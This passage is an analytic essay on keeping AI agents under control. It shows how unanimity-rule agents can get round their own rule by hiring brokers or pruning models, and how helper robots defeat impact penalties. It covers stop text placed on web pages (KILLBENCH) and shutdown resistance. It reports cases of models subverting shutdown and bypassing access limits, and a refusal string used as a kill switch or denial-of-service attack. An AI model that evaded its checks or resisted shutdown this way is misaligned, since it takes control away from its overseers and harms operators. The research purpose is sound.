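where ρ is the chance that the trace phase returns something unsafe. Cui and colleagues call this term negligible, because (1 − Z)^R shrinks towards zero as R grows. But with Z = 0.1 and R = 5, it is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the trace phase were unsafe half the time, the bound would rise by almost 30 percentage points. More rounds would shrink the new term, but they also multiply the old one, and if Z were 0.001, it would take about 4,600 rounds to get (1 − Z)^R below 1%.

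The experiments in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* suggest that the term is far from negligible. The safe models' probabilities came from three Qwen language models' responses to harmful requests, and the hostile models were simulated by altering those probabilities. "Safe rate" means the share of runs that end with a response from a safe model, so abstaining counts as a failure. The last column below gives the share of runs left after subtracting safe responses and abstentions.

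| Setting | Method | From a safe model | Abstained | From a hostile model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Hostile minority | Reliable version | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Colluding hostile models | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Colluding hostile models | Reliable version | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

Both methods run the same first R rounds. The original abstained in roughly 72% of runs with a hostile minority and 83% with collusion, so the reliable version must have entered its trace phase about as often.

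The reliable version gives far more useful responses, and a response it gives is more likely to come from a safe model. With a hostile minority, that was true of 83% of its responses, compared with 72% of those from ordinary consensus sampling. Under collusion, the figures were 68% and about 9%. But the total share of requests that ended with a hostile model's response roughly doubled in both settings. For a chatbot that handles everyday questions, this may be a good trade. For an agent that can move money or delete files, the number of hostile responses that get through probably matters more than their share of all responses. (A response from a hostile model isn't necessarily harmful, and the experiments didn't measure harm directly.)

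Cui and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the system tosses a coin after R failed rounds and either abstains or begins the trace phase. This halves the second term of the bound but brings back half of the abstentions. If a saboteur reduced Z, the system would abstain half the time and otherwise respond from the trace phase, which is the phase hostile models can influence most.

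## Agents that shape their own future default

A designer can loosen the unanimity rule by lowering the agreement threshold. The agent can also loosen it by changing its future default, its future evidence or the rule itself, and all its models may agree on the change. How the agent does this depends largely on how far ahead it looks.

### A small gain that changes the default

Suppose the new supplier offers the factory agent a voucher worth (+0.1, +0.1) today. If the agent uses it, the agent gets a new standing order from tomorrow, a large advance purchase of parts (Y) worth (−1, +6). Y loses 2.4 if the new supplier is punctual and gains 11.6 if it is late, so P would veto Y if anyone proposed it directly.

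A short-sighted agent rates each step only by that day's gain. Using the voucher gains 0.1 under both models, so the agent uses it. The next day Y is its default. Going back to the old order would be worth +1 under P but −6 under Q, so the agent stays with Y because the models disagree. Under P, it has lost 0.9 overall.

Unlike relabelling, this change of default follows from a step the agent approved. The guarantee about later defaults still doesn't protect the agent, because the models rated only the voucher, not Y. A voucher worth 0.001 would have had the same effect.

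An agent that looks one day ahead includes Y in the value of the voucher, so the offer is worth (−0.9, +6.1) and P vetoes it. But the agent also foresees what it will lose by following its own rule.

### A unanimous vote to switch the rule off

Suppose exactly one of two offers will arrive tomorrow, A at (+4, −1) or B at (−1, +4), and each has probability 1/2 under both models. The switch and the insurance had the same values, but the agent could combine them. Here the agent can predict that it will reject whichever offer arrives, because A scores −1 under Q and B scores −1 under P, so it will end up with 0.

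If the agent commits today to accept whichever offer comes, the expected value is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = +1.5 under both P and Q. This beats the default under both models, so the unanimity rule requires the agent to make a commitment that suspends the rule. The commitment can also survive the arrival of the offer. If A comes, cancelling would be better under Q but would lose 4 under P, so the agent cannot cancel once the commitment counts as the default.

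Both models can approve the commitment even if they assign different probabilities to A. If P gives A a probability of p, the commitment is worth 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 under P, which is positive when p is above 20%. Its value under Q is positive as long as Q gives A less than 80%. Wentworth and Lorell suggest in *Why Not Subagents?* that bets or insurance might make a deal possible when beliefs differ further, and in this example they can. Suppose P gives A only 10% and Q gives it 50%, so the commitment is worth −0.5 under P and +1.5 under Q. The agent could add a bet that wins 1 if B arrives and loses 1 if A does. The bet is worth +0.8 under P and 0 under Q, so both models approve the package, which is worth +0.3 under P and +1.5 under Q.

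The incentive also remains when one offer is much more common than the other. If both models assign a 90% probability to the offer being A, Q values the full commitment at −0.5 and vetoes it. But a promise to accept B always and A a quarter of the times it is offered has positive value for both models (+0.8, +0.175). John and David could make the same kind of randomised promise about pizza.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences like these are unstable until they are complete. Elliott Thornley, whose shutdown proposal depends on incomplete preferences, replied in the comments that the instability arises when the agent judges one offer at a time. Under his suggested "Caprice Rule", the agent compares whole sequences of choices and rejects any sequence if another is at least as good under every model and better under at least one.

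| Plan | Value under P | Value under Q |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only A | +2 | −0.5 |
| Accept only B | −0.5 | +2 |
| Accept whichever comes | +1.5 | +1.5 |

Under the Caprice Rule, the agent rejects the plan to refuse both, so it no longer passes up the gain, though it still doesn't rank A against B. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves similar results for a related rule that also applies to whole plans.

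Both rules avoid waste but lose the caution that a unanimity agent's designers wanted. They allow a plan to accept only A, even though Q rates that plan below the default. A designer who wants to keep the veto could require the whole plan to beat the default under every model, in which case only the plan to accept whichever comes would pass.

Petersen also considers whether repeated choices would gradually turn such an agent into one with complete preferences. He proves that they don't if no new options appear. If the agent meets options it had never considered, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the process can go. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, you can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay all along.

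Wentworth objected that real agents don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that knowing the probabilities is enough, as it is in the example with A and B. In his view, a far-sighted agent has a better remedy than completing its preferences. He also pointed out that a short-sighted agent never learns what it missed, so its losses give it no reason to complete them.

*Why Not Subagents?* notes that a designer or a training process may select an agent's preferences in advance to improve its later performance. Training that rewards finished tasks could gradually remove the unanimity rule, even if the agent never plans to escape it.

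### Bargaining over tomorrow's default

Looking ahead protected the agent from the voucher, but it can also make the agent refuse real improvements. If the voucher were worth (+0.5, +0.5), it would be a gain today under both models, but P would still veto it because of the default that came with it.

Economists have found the same effect in negotiations where today's agreement stays in force until the parties replace it. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo*, study two players whose preferences change over time and who must both agree to change a policy. The earlier version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2011), uses government spending as an example. In a recession, everyone may favour spending more, but fiscal conservatives refuse because they expect liberals to veto cuts when the economy recovers. In a boom, liberals refuse cuts because they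 expect conservatives to veto increases in the next recession.

The model has two policies, left and right, and each player votes for a favoured policy unless the other is better by more than some cutoff. If one player raises its cutoff, the default will probably last longer, so the other has more reason to care which policy is the default and to raise its own cutoff too. In one numerical example, the players' actual preferences differ 34% of the time, but they vote for different policies 77% of the time. Both players prefer the right-hand policy on average, but one still votes with a bias towards the left, because the default matters only when they disagree.

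If the players are patient enough, this can end in complete gridlock, where they never agree on a change. In the 2016 paper, gridlock is possible even between players with almost identical preferences. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2018) finds that the distortion grows with how much consensus an institution requires, so it is worst under unanimity.

Legislators have different goals, but the effect doesn't depend on rivalry. A unanimity agent's models differ only in their forecasts, and P's honest forecast of what will follow from using the voucher has to include Q's future veto. A set of well-behaved models could therefore block more and more improvements as the agent plans further ahead.

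An inherited default can also help both sides. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) studies two parties that divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to themselves. A randomly chosen party proposes each budget, which takes effect only if the other party accepts it. If spending on the public good falls to zero whenever they disagree, the proposer can get almost anything accepted, much like an official who threatens voters with a budget of zero.

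In the working-paper version, Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2012), each party gives the public good a weight relative to money for itself. With weights of 0.3 and 0.2, the efficient choice is to spend half the budget on the public good, but the first party spends only 30% when in power and the second only 20%. When last year's spending is the default instead, the party out of power can reject a proposal and keep that spending, which moves spending closer to the efficient level. Both parties expect to gain from this default if they are patient, power changes hands often and they value the public good similarly.

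In that model, the parties' values stay the same from year to year. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) lets those values change. The inherited default then leads to one of two problems. Either spending stays at its old level after circumstances have changed, or it depends on which party makes the next proposal.

They show that the parties can avoid both problems by separating today's decision from tomorrow's default. With two periods, combining temporary and permanent spending is enough. With more periods, the parties need programmes with well-chosen expiry dates. If circumstances change at random, they need rules that depend on them, such as those for Canada's unemployment benefits, which last longer where local unemployment is high.

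The factory agent could use the same idea. If the supplier let it use the voucher without changing tomorrow's standing order, both models would approve and the default would stay the same. Committing to accept whichever of A and B arrives is also a rule that depends on circumstances.

### Baselines that an agent can get round

Research on side effects has a similar short-sighted agent. Victoria Krakovna and her co-authors tested their three baselines on simulated robots in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry restaurant customer. If the baseline is the starting state, in which nobody has eaten the sushi, the robot has a reason to take the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. Using a world in which the robot never acted as the baseline avoids this interference but leads to offsetting, in which the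 robot undoes its own work, for example by putting a rescued vase back on its belt.

The stepwise baseline, in which the robot skips only its last action, removes both incentives. But in its simple form, it misses delayed damage. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next comparison, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The voucher works in much the same way, since the harm becomes part of the default before any model has counted it. Krakovna and her co-authors correct for this by comparing two forecasts, one in which the robot takes the last action and then does nothing, and one in which it skips that action and does nothing from then on.

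Stuart Armstrong found a way to evade the stepwise baseline that looking ahead doesn't fully prevent. In his essay *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot's goal is to reach a blue button, and its penalty depends on how much its actions change its ability to reach a red one. The robot builds a second robot from nearby parts and programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act without restriction. This never changes how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, so the first robot incurs no penalty. From then on it does nothing, which by definition incurs no penalty, while the second robot can act.

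If the penalty looks further ahead, the builder can program the helper to behave well only while the builder follows the policy used in the forecast. Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes more generally that a helper of this kind completely undermines every impact measure that uses the stepwise baseline. A baseline in which the builder never acted somewhat limits the helper, but the builder can still gain by giving up control over the helper.

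The robot may not need a helper. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, Armstrong describes a robot eight squares from the blue button by the direct route and 46 by a detour. The direct route passes close to the red button, and the robot incurs penalties for being *able* to reach it. It would therefore accept a one-off penalty to block itself from moving south for several turns, a direction it would not have taken anyway, and then walk straight to the blue button. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong redescribes the problem so that the robot's preferences are formally consistent over time, but the robot then moves to a state in which the unwanted actions are unavailable.

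A unanimity agent could bypass its own rule in a similar way. Even if the operator has locked the rule so that the agent can't edit it, the agent could hire a broker today to accept whichever of A and B arrives tomorrow. If the broker charges 1, the contract is worth (+0.5, +0.5) and both models approve it. The broker then accepts A or B the next day without the agent acting or changing its rule.

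*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, partly because it guarantees that not acting incurs no penalty, which is the property that Armstrong's robot exploits.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a way to insure agents' actions. It compares each action with a do-nothing option that a contract can specify. Side effects include actions such as payments, database writes and legal commitments, if the agent can't freely undo them, but not internal reasoning. Hiring the broker would probably count as a side effect, but if an agent stopped consulting one of its models while it reasoned, that might not.

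### Avoiding evidence and pruning models

An agent that expects a message to dilate its models' probabilities may pay to avoid the message, as the coin-betting agent would. It can keep its models in agreement by choosing what to read, without changing its rule or its default.

If one of the models is correct, this does no harm by that model's estimate. The danger is greater when all of them are wrong. Suppose every model rates a supplier at +1 and predicts that the supplier's inspection report would only start a dispute. If the report would have shown that the supplier is bankrupt, the agent has avoided the only document that could have corrected the models.

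Operators can't just forbid agents to skip evidence, because sometimes not looking is the right choice. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests language-model agents in situations where reading something permanently prevents the agent from making a change it needs to make. A careful agent has to reason that it can make the change only if it doesn't look. The paper also notes that recent evaluations of tool use focus on calls that change something and treat an unnecessary read as a wasted call at worst. In such an evaluation, an agent that avoided inconvenient evidence might just look efficient.

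Pruning ends the disagreement by removing one of the models. The agent normally won't remove Q, because with P alone it would accept A and refuse B, and that plan is worth −0.5 under Q. It won't remove P for the same reason. But a coin toss to decide which model to remove is acceptable under both. Half the time the agent would accept only A and half the time only B, which averages +0.75 under each model. Accepting whichever offer comes is worth twice as much, but if that isn't possible, the toss is still better than keeping both models. The agent would also have only one model for every later decision, so a far-sighted agent would have to count the effects on those decisions.

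Dziuda and Loeper describe a 2010 study of financial contracts by Montagnes, in which the current contract is the default in later negotiations and both sides may prefer to agree in advance to let one of them make the later decisions.

A short-sighted agent could lose a model less deliberately. If dropping Q frees computing time worth +0.1 under both models, then dropping it beats the default under both, as the voucher did. The same applies if the agent can adjust the test that decides which models count as plausible. A slightly stricter test saves time now, but it permanently removes a model that could have blocked later actions.

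Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, found a related problem in agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent's existing values give it a motive to manipulate what it will learn. His remedy is to remove that motive by making the agent "indifferent". A designer could try something similar here by taking the value of any change to the model set and subtracting whatever the agent expects to gain from less disagreement. The coin toss would then be worth (0, 0), so the agent would have no reason to propose it. But it would also have no reason to protect its models, so the saving of 0.1 in computing time could still be enough to make it change them.

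### Testing the remedies

A default that the agent can't influence protects it from the voucher. For example, the operator could record the current supplier as the default and allow only a unanimous vote on Y itself to change the record. The agent could then use the voucher and return to its old order the next day, provided that order is still available. If using the voucher cancelled the old contract, the recorded default can't restore it.

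Fixing the default from outside also removes the reason for strategic vetoes. Dziuda and Loeper show that each player then votes for the option they prefer under current conditions. They also show that some outside default, chosen separately for each set of conditions, does at least as well as an inherited one. A single outside default for all conditions is less reliable. In one of their examples, an inherited default sometimes does slightly better when conditions alternate but each phase is long.

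*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for another kind of baseline, which measures an agent against the expected performance of one that always hands its decisions to a human. The agent being measured can't improve its score by lowering this baseline through its own actions, because the baseline agent never acts on its own. But the agent being measured has to estimate how well the human would do, and its models may disagree about that as well.

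None of these baselines removes the incentive to switch the rule off, because committing to accept either A or B is worth 1.5 more than refusing both, regardless of who set the default.

Locking the rule and the model set would stop the agent from editing them, but the agent could still hire the broker. The operator could count a broker's choices as the agent's own, so that accepting A through a broker needs the same approval as accepting it directly. Armstrong explains that such a rule is hard to write because a helper needn't be something that makes choices. In one of his examples, it is a rolling boulder. An agent that sets a boulder rolling determines a later outcome without leaving the operator any helper's decisions to inspect.

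Choosing whole plans is more promising, because the agent can get the +1.5 without escaping from anything. But the agent has to foresee the kinds of offer that may arrive, and the operator has to accept that it will sometimes take A on a day when Q rates A at −1. Most operators would probably accept this if the −1 means a slightly worse price for parts, but if it means deleting a folder that other people use, they may want the action blocked however much the agent gains on other days. The designer would then have to exclude such actions before the agent compares plans. The agent would again be giving up gains that all its models expect, so it would again have a reason to hire the broker.

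## Freezing an agent on purpose as a safety brake

A safety brake is a freeze that someone causes on purpose to stop an agent from doing more damage. An operator needs one when, for example, a purchasing agent has started ordering from a fraudulent firm or a web agent is copying customers' records.

### What a working brake needs

The default has to be safe for as long as the agent is frozen. Suppose an agent runs the factory's furnace and by default leaves the burner at its current setting. If the furnace is overheating, freezing the agent keeps the burner on. The designer could make "burner off" the default instead, but then every accidental freeze would let the metal solidify inside.

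The signal has to reach the agent before it acts. A notice on a bank's confirmation page is useless if the agent reads that page only after sending the money.

The freeze also has to cover whatever the agent has already started. If an agent has queued 10,000 emails, the mail server can keep sending them after the agent stops. Freezing the factory agent wouldn't stop a broker it had hired the day before.

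The agent must also neither avoid nor resist the signal. If it has learned that visiting a certain website tends to end its tasks, it may get the same data from a copy of the site and never see the signal.

A brake works only if all four conditions hold. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only 66% of the time.

### Stop commands and induced disagreement

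A brake can be a stop command, which the agent obeys because of who gave it, or a signal that makes the agent's models disagree, so that the unanimity rule keeps it at its default. Such a signal could work on an agent that has no stop function, but its effect depends on what the agent believes about the signal.

Suppose an action gains 1 if it is harmless and loses 9 if it is harmful, and every model expects 5% of such actions to be harmful. The action is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5, so the agent would take it. The operator then sends a warning. Model P thinks warnings arrive at random, so its estimate stays at +0.5. Model Q expects a warning before every harmful action and before 10% of harmless ones. After the warning, Q puts the chance of harm at

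0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 34.5%,

which makes the action worth about −2.4. Q vetoes it and the agent freezes.

If the operator uses the warning as an all-purpose brake, for drills or whenever it wants a pause, most of the actions it interrupts will be harmless. A freeze normally keeps the agent from seeing this, but the operator may review an action and then let it go ahead. Each time such an action proves harmless, Q loses weight relative to P, because Q gave that outcome a probability of 65.5% and P gave it 95%. If the two models start with equal weight and the agent applies the plausibility test of Bengio and colleagues with α at 0.01, Q drops out of the set after 13 false alarms, and the agent ignores the warning from then on.

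Dilation can wear off too. Shishkin and Ortoleva's message about a ball's colour keeps the agent from betting only while its models disagree about how often such messages are true. If the agent checks enough old messages to learn that they are true 50% of the time, the next message carries no information about the colour, so the bet is again worth +1 and the agent takes it. An agent that plans ahead can resist sooner by committing to its bet before any message arrives.

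A stop command doesn't have to be evidence of anything. An agent that is disposed to obey will still obey after a hundred drills.

Disagreement also blocks only changes, so it is a poor way to end a harmful default. Suppose the present supplier's parts have begun to crack, and both models rate continuing to order at −5 and cancelling all orders at −1. The agent would cancel without any help. If the operator tries to halt everything by sending a message that lowers Q's rating of cancelling to −6, this blocks the cancellation and the cracked parts keep arriving. The operator needs the models to agree to end this default. A stop command can specify the desired state, such as "cancel all open orders", provided the agent can recognise a genuine command and will obey it.

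### Halting a malicious web agent

In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) tested whether text on a website can stop an agent that someone has directed to do harm. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, assumes the defender controls the website but has no access to the agent. They first posted it in November 2025 and have since updated it with newer models.

The benchmark's 550 harmful requests cover eight kinds of harm on seven test websites, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning a site for security holes. The researchers disguised the requests in ten standard ways, because agents often refused the plain versions before reaching the stopping text. They also took 250 harmless tasks from an earlier benchmark to see whether the text would stop legitimate agents.

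They built four kinds of agent: an ordinary text-based one, one that also looks at images, one told by its operator to ignore any signal to halt, and an "uncensored" one, based on an open model with its safety training removed. The first three kinds each ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6.

The defender had four methods: a handwritten command to stop, a legal notice citing laws on computer misuse, a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised against a smaller model, and AutoGuard, which was text hidden in the page's code. The AutoGuard text is meant to make the agent conclude for itself that its task is illegitimate. To find it, the researchers had one language model draft candidates, then used a learning algorithm to pick the one that worked best against a panel of other models.

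A run counts as a success only if the agent stops as soon as it reads the text, before any harmful action. The main measure leaves out runs in which the agent refuses before seeing the text. If the agent refuses early in 40 of 100 runs and stops on reading the text in 30, the stop rate is 30/60, or 50%. The first column below averages this rate over all 13 combinations of agent and model. The second gives the share of *all* harmful runs on GPT-5.2 that the text stopped.

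| Text on the page | Average stop rate | Harmful runs stopped, GPT-5.2 | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.7% |
| Command to stop | 46.3% | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 6.1% | 48.4% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 50.0% | 22.0% |

The highest stop rate was 98.1%, for AutoGuard against the image-reading agent on Grok-4.3. Stop rates varied widely between models, averaging 46.2% across the methods for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma4. With no text to stop it, Gemma4 completed 99.5% of the harmful requests.

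Telling the agent in advance to ignore halt signals weakened every method. AutoGuard's average fell to 16.4% and the command's to 7.7%, so the text designed to change the agent's judgement held up better than the command. This complicates the contrast between commands and beliefs, because a command has no special force over an agent that someone else has trained or instructed to disregard it.

The uncensored agent never refused a request on its own, but the command still stopped it 36.4% of the time and AutoGuard stopped it 39.5% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing safety training changes how a model treats its user's requests but leaves its response to web content largely intact. The agent had also lost its respect for the law, so the legal notice stopped it only 0.16% of the time.

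As the last column of the table shows, the command and the legal notice also stopped nearly every legitimate agent, and AutoGuard cut GPT-5.2's successes on harmless tasks by almost three-quarters. The optimised string stopped fewer legitimate agents, mainly because it hardly worked. Anyone who can put such text on a page could use it to stop agents from doing useful work.

Lee and colleagues propose writing text that takes effect only for certain tasks, or training AutoGuard with a penalty for stopping harmless agents. Until one of these works, a site could put the text only where harm is concentrated, such as payment pages and bulk downloads. In the long run, they would prefer an authenticated channel for sites to state rules that agents must follow.

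The stop rates are upper limits, because the researchers always placed the text on the second page the agent visited and made sure the agent's software passed it on. If a real agent saw the text on 60% of its visits and stopped half the times it saw it, the brake would work 30% of the time. The researchers ran each combination only once and didn't check whether the agents that carried on had succeeded in doing harm. Every agent was a single language model, so the results don't show how often such text would make a set of models disagree.

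### Whether an agent would prevent its own freezing

Suppose an agent will earn $10 if somebody switches it off early and $100 if nobody does, and the two are equally likely. For $1 it can disable the switch, which raises its chance of running to the end to 99%. Its expected earnings go from $55 to 0.01 × $9 + 0.99 × $99 = $98.10, so an ordinary expected-utility maximiser pays. The unanimity rule also allows the payment if all the models predict a similar gain.

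*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes removing the agent's motive to disable its off switch. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life up to shutdown. A POST agent prefers some lives to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two lives of different lengths. Suppose disabling the switch makes a long life more likely but costs the agent $1, leaving it with $9 instead of $10 in a short life and $99 instead of $100 in a long one. The agent doesn't disable the switch, because doing so would make it worse off at either length and a better chance of the long life doesn't compensate.

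Ordinary indifference wouldn't achieve this, because any small improvement to the long life would give the agent a reason to resist shutdown, and any small improvement to the short life would give it a reason to seek it. A POST agent still has no preference between the two, however much either improves. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown comes.

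Thornley's agents choose at random when they lack a preference, so they don't follow Bewley's rule. A unanimity agent keeps its default instead. One of Thornley's reasons for random choice is that some menus have no obvious status quo. If a unanimity agent's models did lack this preference, its behavior would depend largely on how the operator had described the default. If the default is a policy, such as "fill the orders and leave the switch alone", the agent needs every model's approval to disable the switch. If the default is the state of being switched on, the agent might treat protecting that state as part of keeping its default.

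An agent that accepts being shut down for good might still resist a pause. Suppose an agent will run for ten days whatever happens, and will earn $100 if left alone or $50 if somebody freezes it for half that time. Both lives have the same length, so a POST agent can prefer the first, and it would pay up to $50 to avoid the freeze. Thornley notes that similar conditions could apply wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within each of several contexts but not between them. A designer could perhaps treat lives with different amounts of frozen time as separate contexts, but that is a different training target from POST.

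POST also removes only the agent's willingness to give something up for a longer life. If disabling the switch required no sacrifice, the agent might do it by chance. If disabling it also improved the agent's work at every possible length of its life, the agent would prefer to do it.

Thornley proposes training a POST agent to choose at random between lives of different lengths, by giving it less reward when it keeps choosing the same length and hiding its earlier choices from it. Thornley and co-authors found that this worked well on simple reinforcement-learning agents. Thornley calls the proposal a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed both to give an agent the right goals and to make it averse to resisting shutdown.

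Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also rely on incomplete preferences, but the human's rather than the agent's. They study a game in which a robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person who may switch it off. The robot infers the person's preferences from their choices. If the person is fully rational, the robot always does best to defer. But someone who has to choose between incomparable options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot interprets this as irrationality, so it has less reason to defer. The remedy is to let people answer that they can't compare the options.

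For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues make obedience infinitely more important than the task, so the robot considers the task only when its options are equally obedient. If obeying a stop command added only a finite amount to the robot's utility, say 100, a task worth 150 would be reason enough to disobey. The strict ranking suits a stop command because no task can outweigh it, but it may go too far under uncertainty. A robot that compared expected obedience first would abandon any amount of useful work to make itself a millionth less likely to miss a command.

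An agent could also obey every stop command and still keep running by persuading its overseer never to give one. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt address this in *Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms* (2023) with "shutdown instructability", which requires the agent to follow the overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Thornley similarly treats an agent as resisting shutdown if it avoids shutdown by manipulating the user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user.

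### What models do when something restricts them

Experiments have found language models resisting shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and others in which a model working through a series of tasks learns that starting the next one will trigger its shutdown. Models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. When told to allow shutdown, most models resisted more often if the instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence, than if it was in the user's message.

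Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less dramatic behaviour on real websites. Claude accessed data that a site had restricted to people who had an access token or had paid a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. It also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

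The restrictions in these cases were closer to the accidental brakes that an agent meets all the time, and none was a command to end the task. Claude treated at least some of them as obstacles to get past. It's impossible to tell how typical this was. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic was also looking for unintended actions, so it wouldn't have listed a run in which Claude met a barrier and stopped.

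A report that Anthropic published a month earlier bears more directly on whether doubt can serve as a brake. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had attacked real systems. Anthropic then altered one transcript to include stronger signs that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely but kept attacking. In some of the original incidents, however, the models tried to stop the task. A single language model can raise its estimate of the danger and still carry on, whereas a strict unanimity agent would have frozen if even one of its models had expected enough harm.

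Developers can put the brake outside the agent, so that it works without the agent having to read a signal or agree to stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The agent might still learn to act in ways that the classifier misses.

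Anthropic reported in October that its new tooling blocked every case it had described, according to Rijo, but Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that the tooling works reliably. That caution seems right, since known cases are easier to catch than new ones. An outside brake also doesn't ensure that the agent stops at a safe point. If the brake ends a task after the agent has deleted an old backup but before it has written the new one, the company has no backup.

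## Freezing an agent as denial of service

In early 2026, anyone could halt agents built on Anthropic's Claude models with a line of text that Anthropic had published. The line stopped harmless agents as well as harmful ones, as did the stopping text in Lee and colleagues' tests.

### A test string that anyone could use

Claude can stream its answers a few words at a time while separate classifiers check for content that breaks Anthropic's policies. If a classifier intervenes, the stream ends early and the developer's program receives a code meaning "refusal". A program that isn't written to handle this may show its user half a sentence or nothing. Anthropic published a string of characters that always caused a refusal so that developers could test their programs without writing a forbidden prompt.

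The string also worked when somebody other than the developer supplied it. Nick Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an attacker could put it, including retrieved documents, tool output and group chats. Lizzie Moratti, who posts as morattisec, reported in January 2026 that Claude halted even when given a link to the documentation page and asked what it was.

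The halt could continue past the message that caused it, because a chat program usually sends the model the whole saved conversation with each new message. Once the string was in the history, every later request contained it and was refused too. Anthropic told developers to remove or rewrite the turn containing the string. But the refusal came with no explanation, and a program that didn't check for the refusal code would keep sending the same history.

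The classifier could block anything Claude wrote, and the string reliably triggered a block, so no disagreement between models was needed.

### Kill switch or attack

The blogger Aphyr put the string on every page of a personal site to reduce spam from language models. The change took days to take full effect because Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching it again. The string would also have blocked readers who asked Claude about a post for harmless reasons.

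In March 2026, Wikipedia editors discovered that an account called TomWikiAssist was an AI agent built on Claude. It had been writing new articles, which the site's rules didn't allow. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an editor used the string as a kill switch and the agent fell silent. Another editor then blocked the account.

For the agent's operator, the same event was an outage. tom's *The Refusal String Attack*, a post on the agent's own blog, describes a scheduled task that fetched the account's talk page on every run and died each time. It left no error message, only usage policy violations in the logs. Removing Wikipedia from the task's goals didn't help, probably because the saved context from earlier runs still contained the string. It took twelve hours of debugging to find the cause. As tom (2026) explains in *What Pausing Tells You*, the same task also dealt with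 email, GitHub and the blog, so a string meant to stop edits to Wikipedia had stopped unrelated work. (The operator, Bryan Jacobs, has said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the episode, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), so the posts may partly reflect his view.)

When another editor tried the string about a week later, the agent kept working because Jacobs had changed the code to replace the string before it reached the model. The agent tried to file a complaint against the editor and posted a warning to other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

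Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, according to Frichette. A later version of Anthropic's documentation, *Streaming refusals*, no longer includes the string but still tells developers to reset the conversation after a refusal. The patch protected operators from sabotage, but it also prevented site owners and editors from using the string to stop agents.

### When a refusal counts as a pass

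An attacker may also want to stop an agent that carries out inspections. Lukasz Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated audit in which a model reads a document and decides which checks to run on it. If the document contains the string, the model stops before running any checks, and the record can look like a normal completion. Frichette adds that a dishonest customer could put the string in their own sessions to stop a bot that enforces a service's rules.

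Malware authors have found that they don't need a special string to stop an AI model, because they can trigger its ordinary safety filters. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) reports on spyware that contains text about nuclear and biological weapons in a part of the file that doesn't affect how the program runs. The security firm ESET found a similar trick in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine.

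David Cohen (2026) reports in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that the security firm JFrog gave one such file to several models. Claude's filter blocked the analysis in every setup. Gemini's filter blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported the malware. In the blocked cases, the model had already begun to point out the suspicious code when the filter replaced its answer with a refusal.

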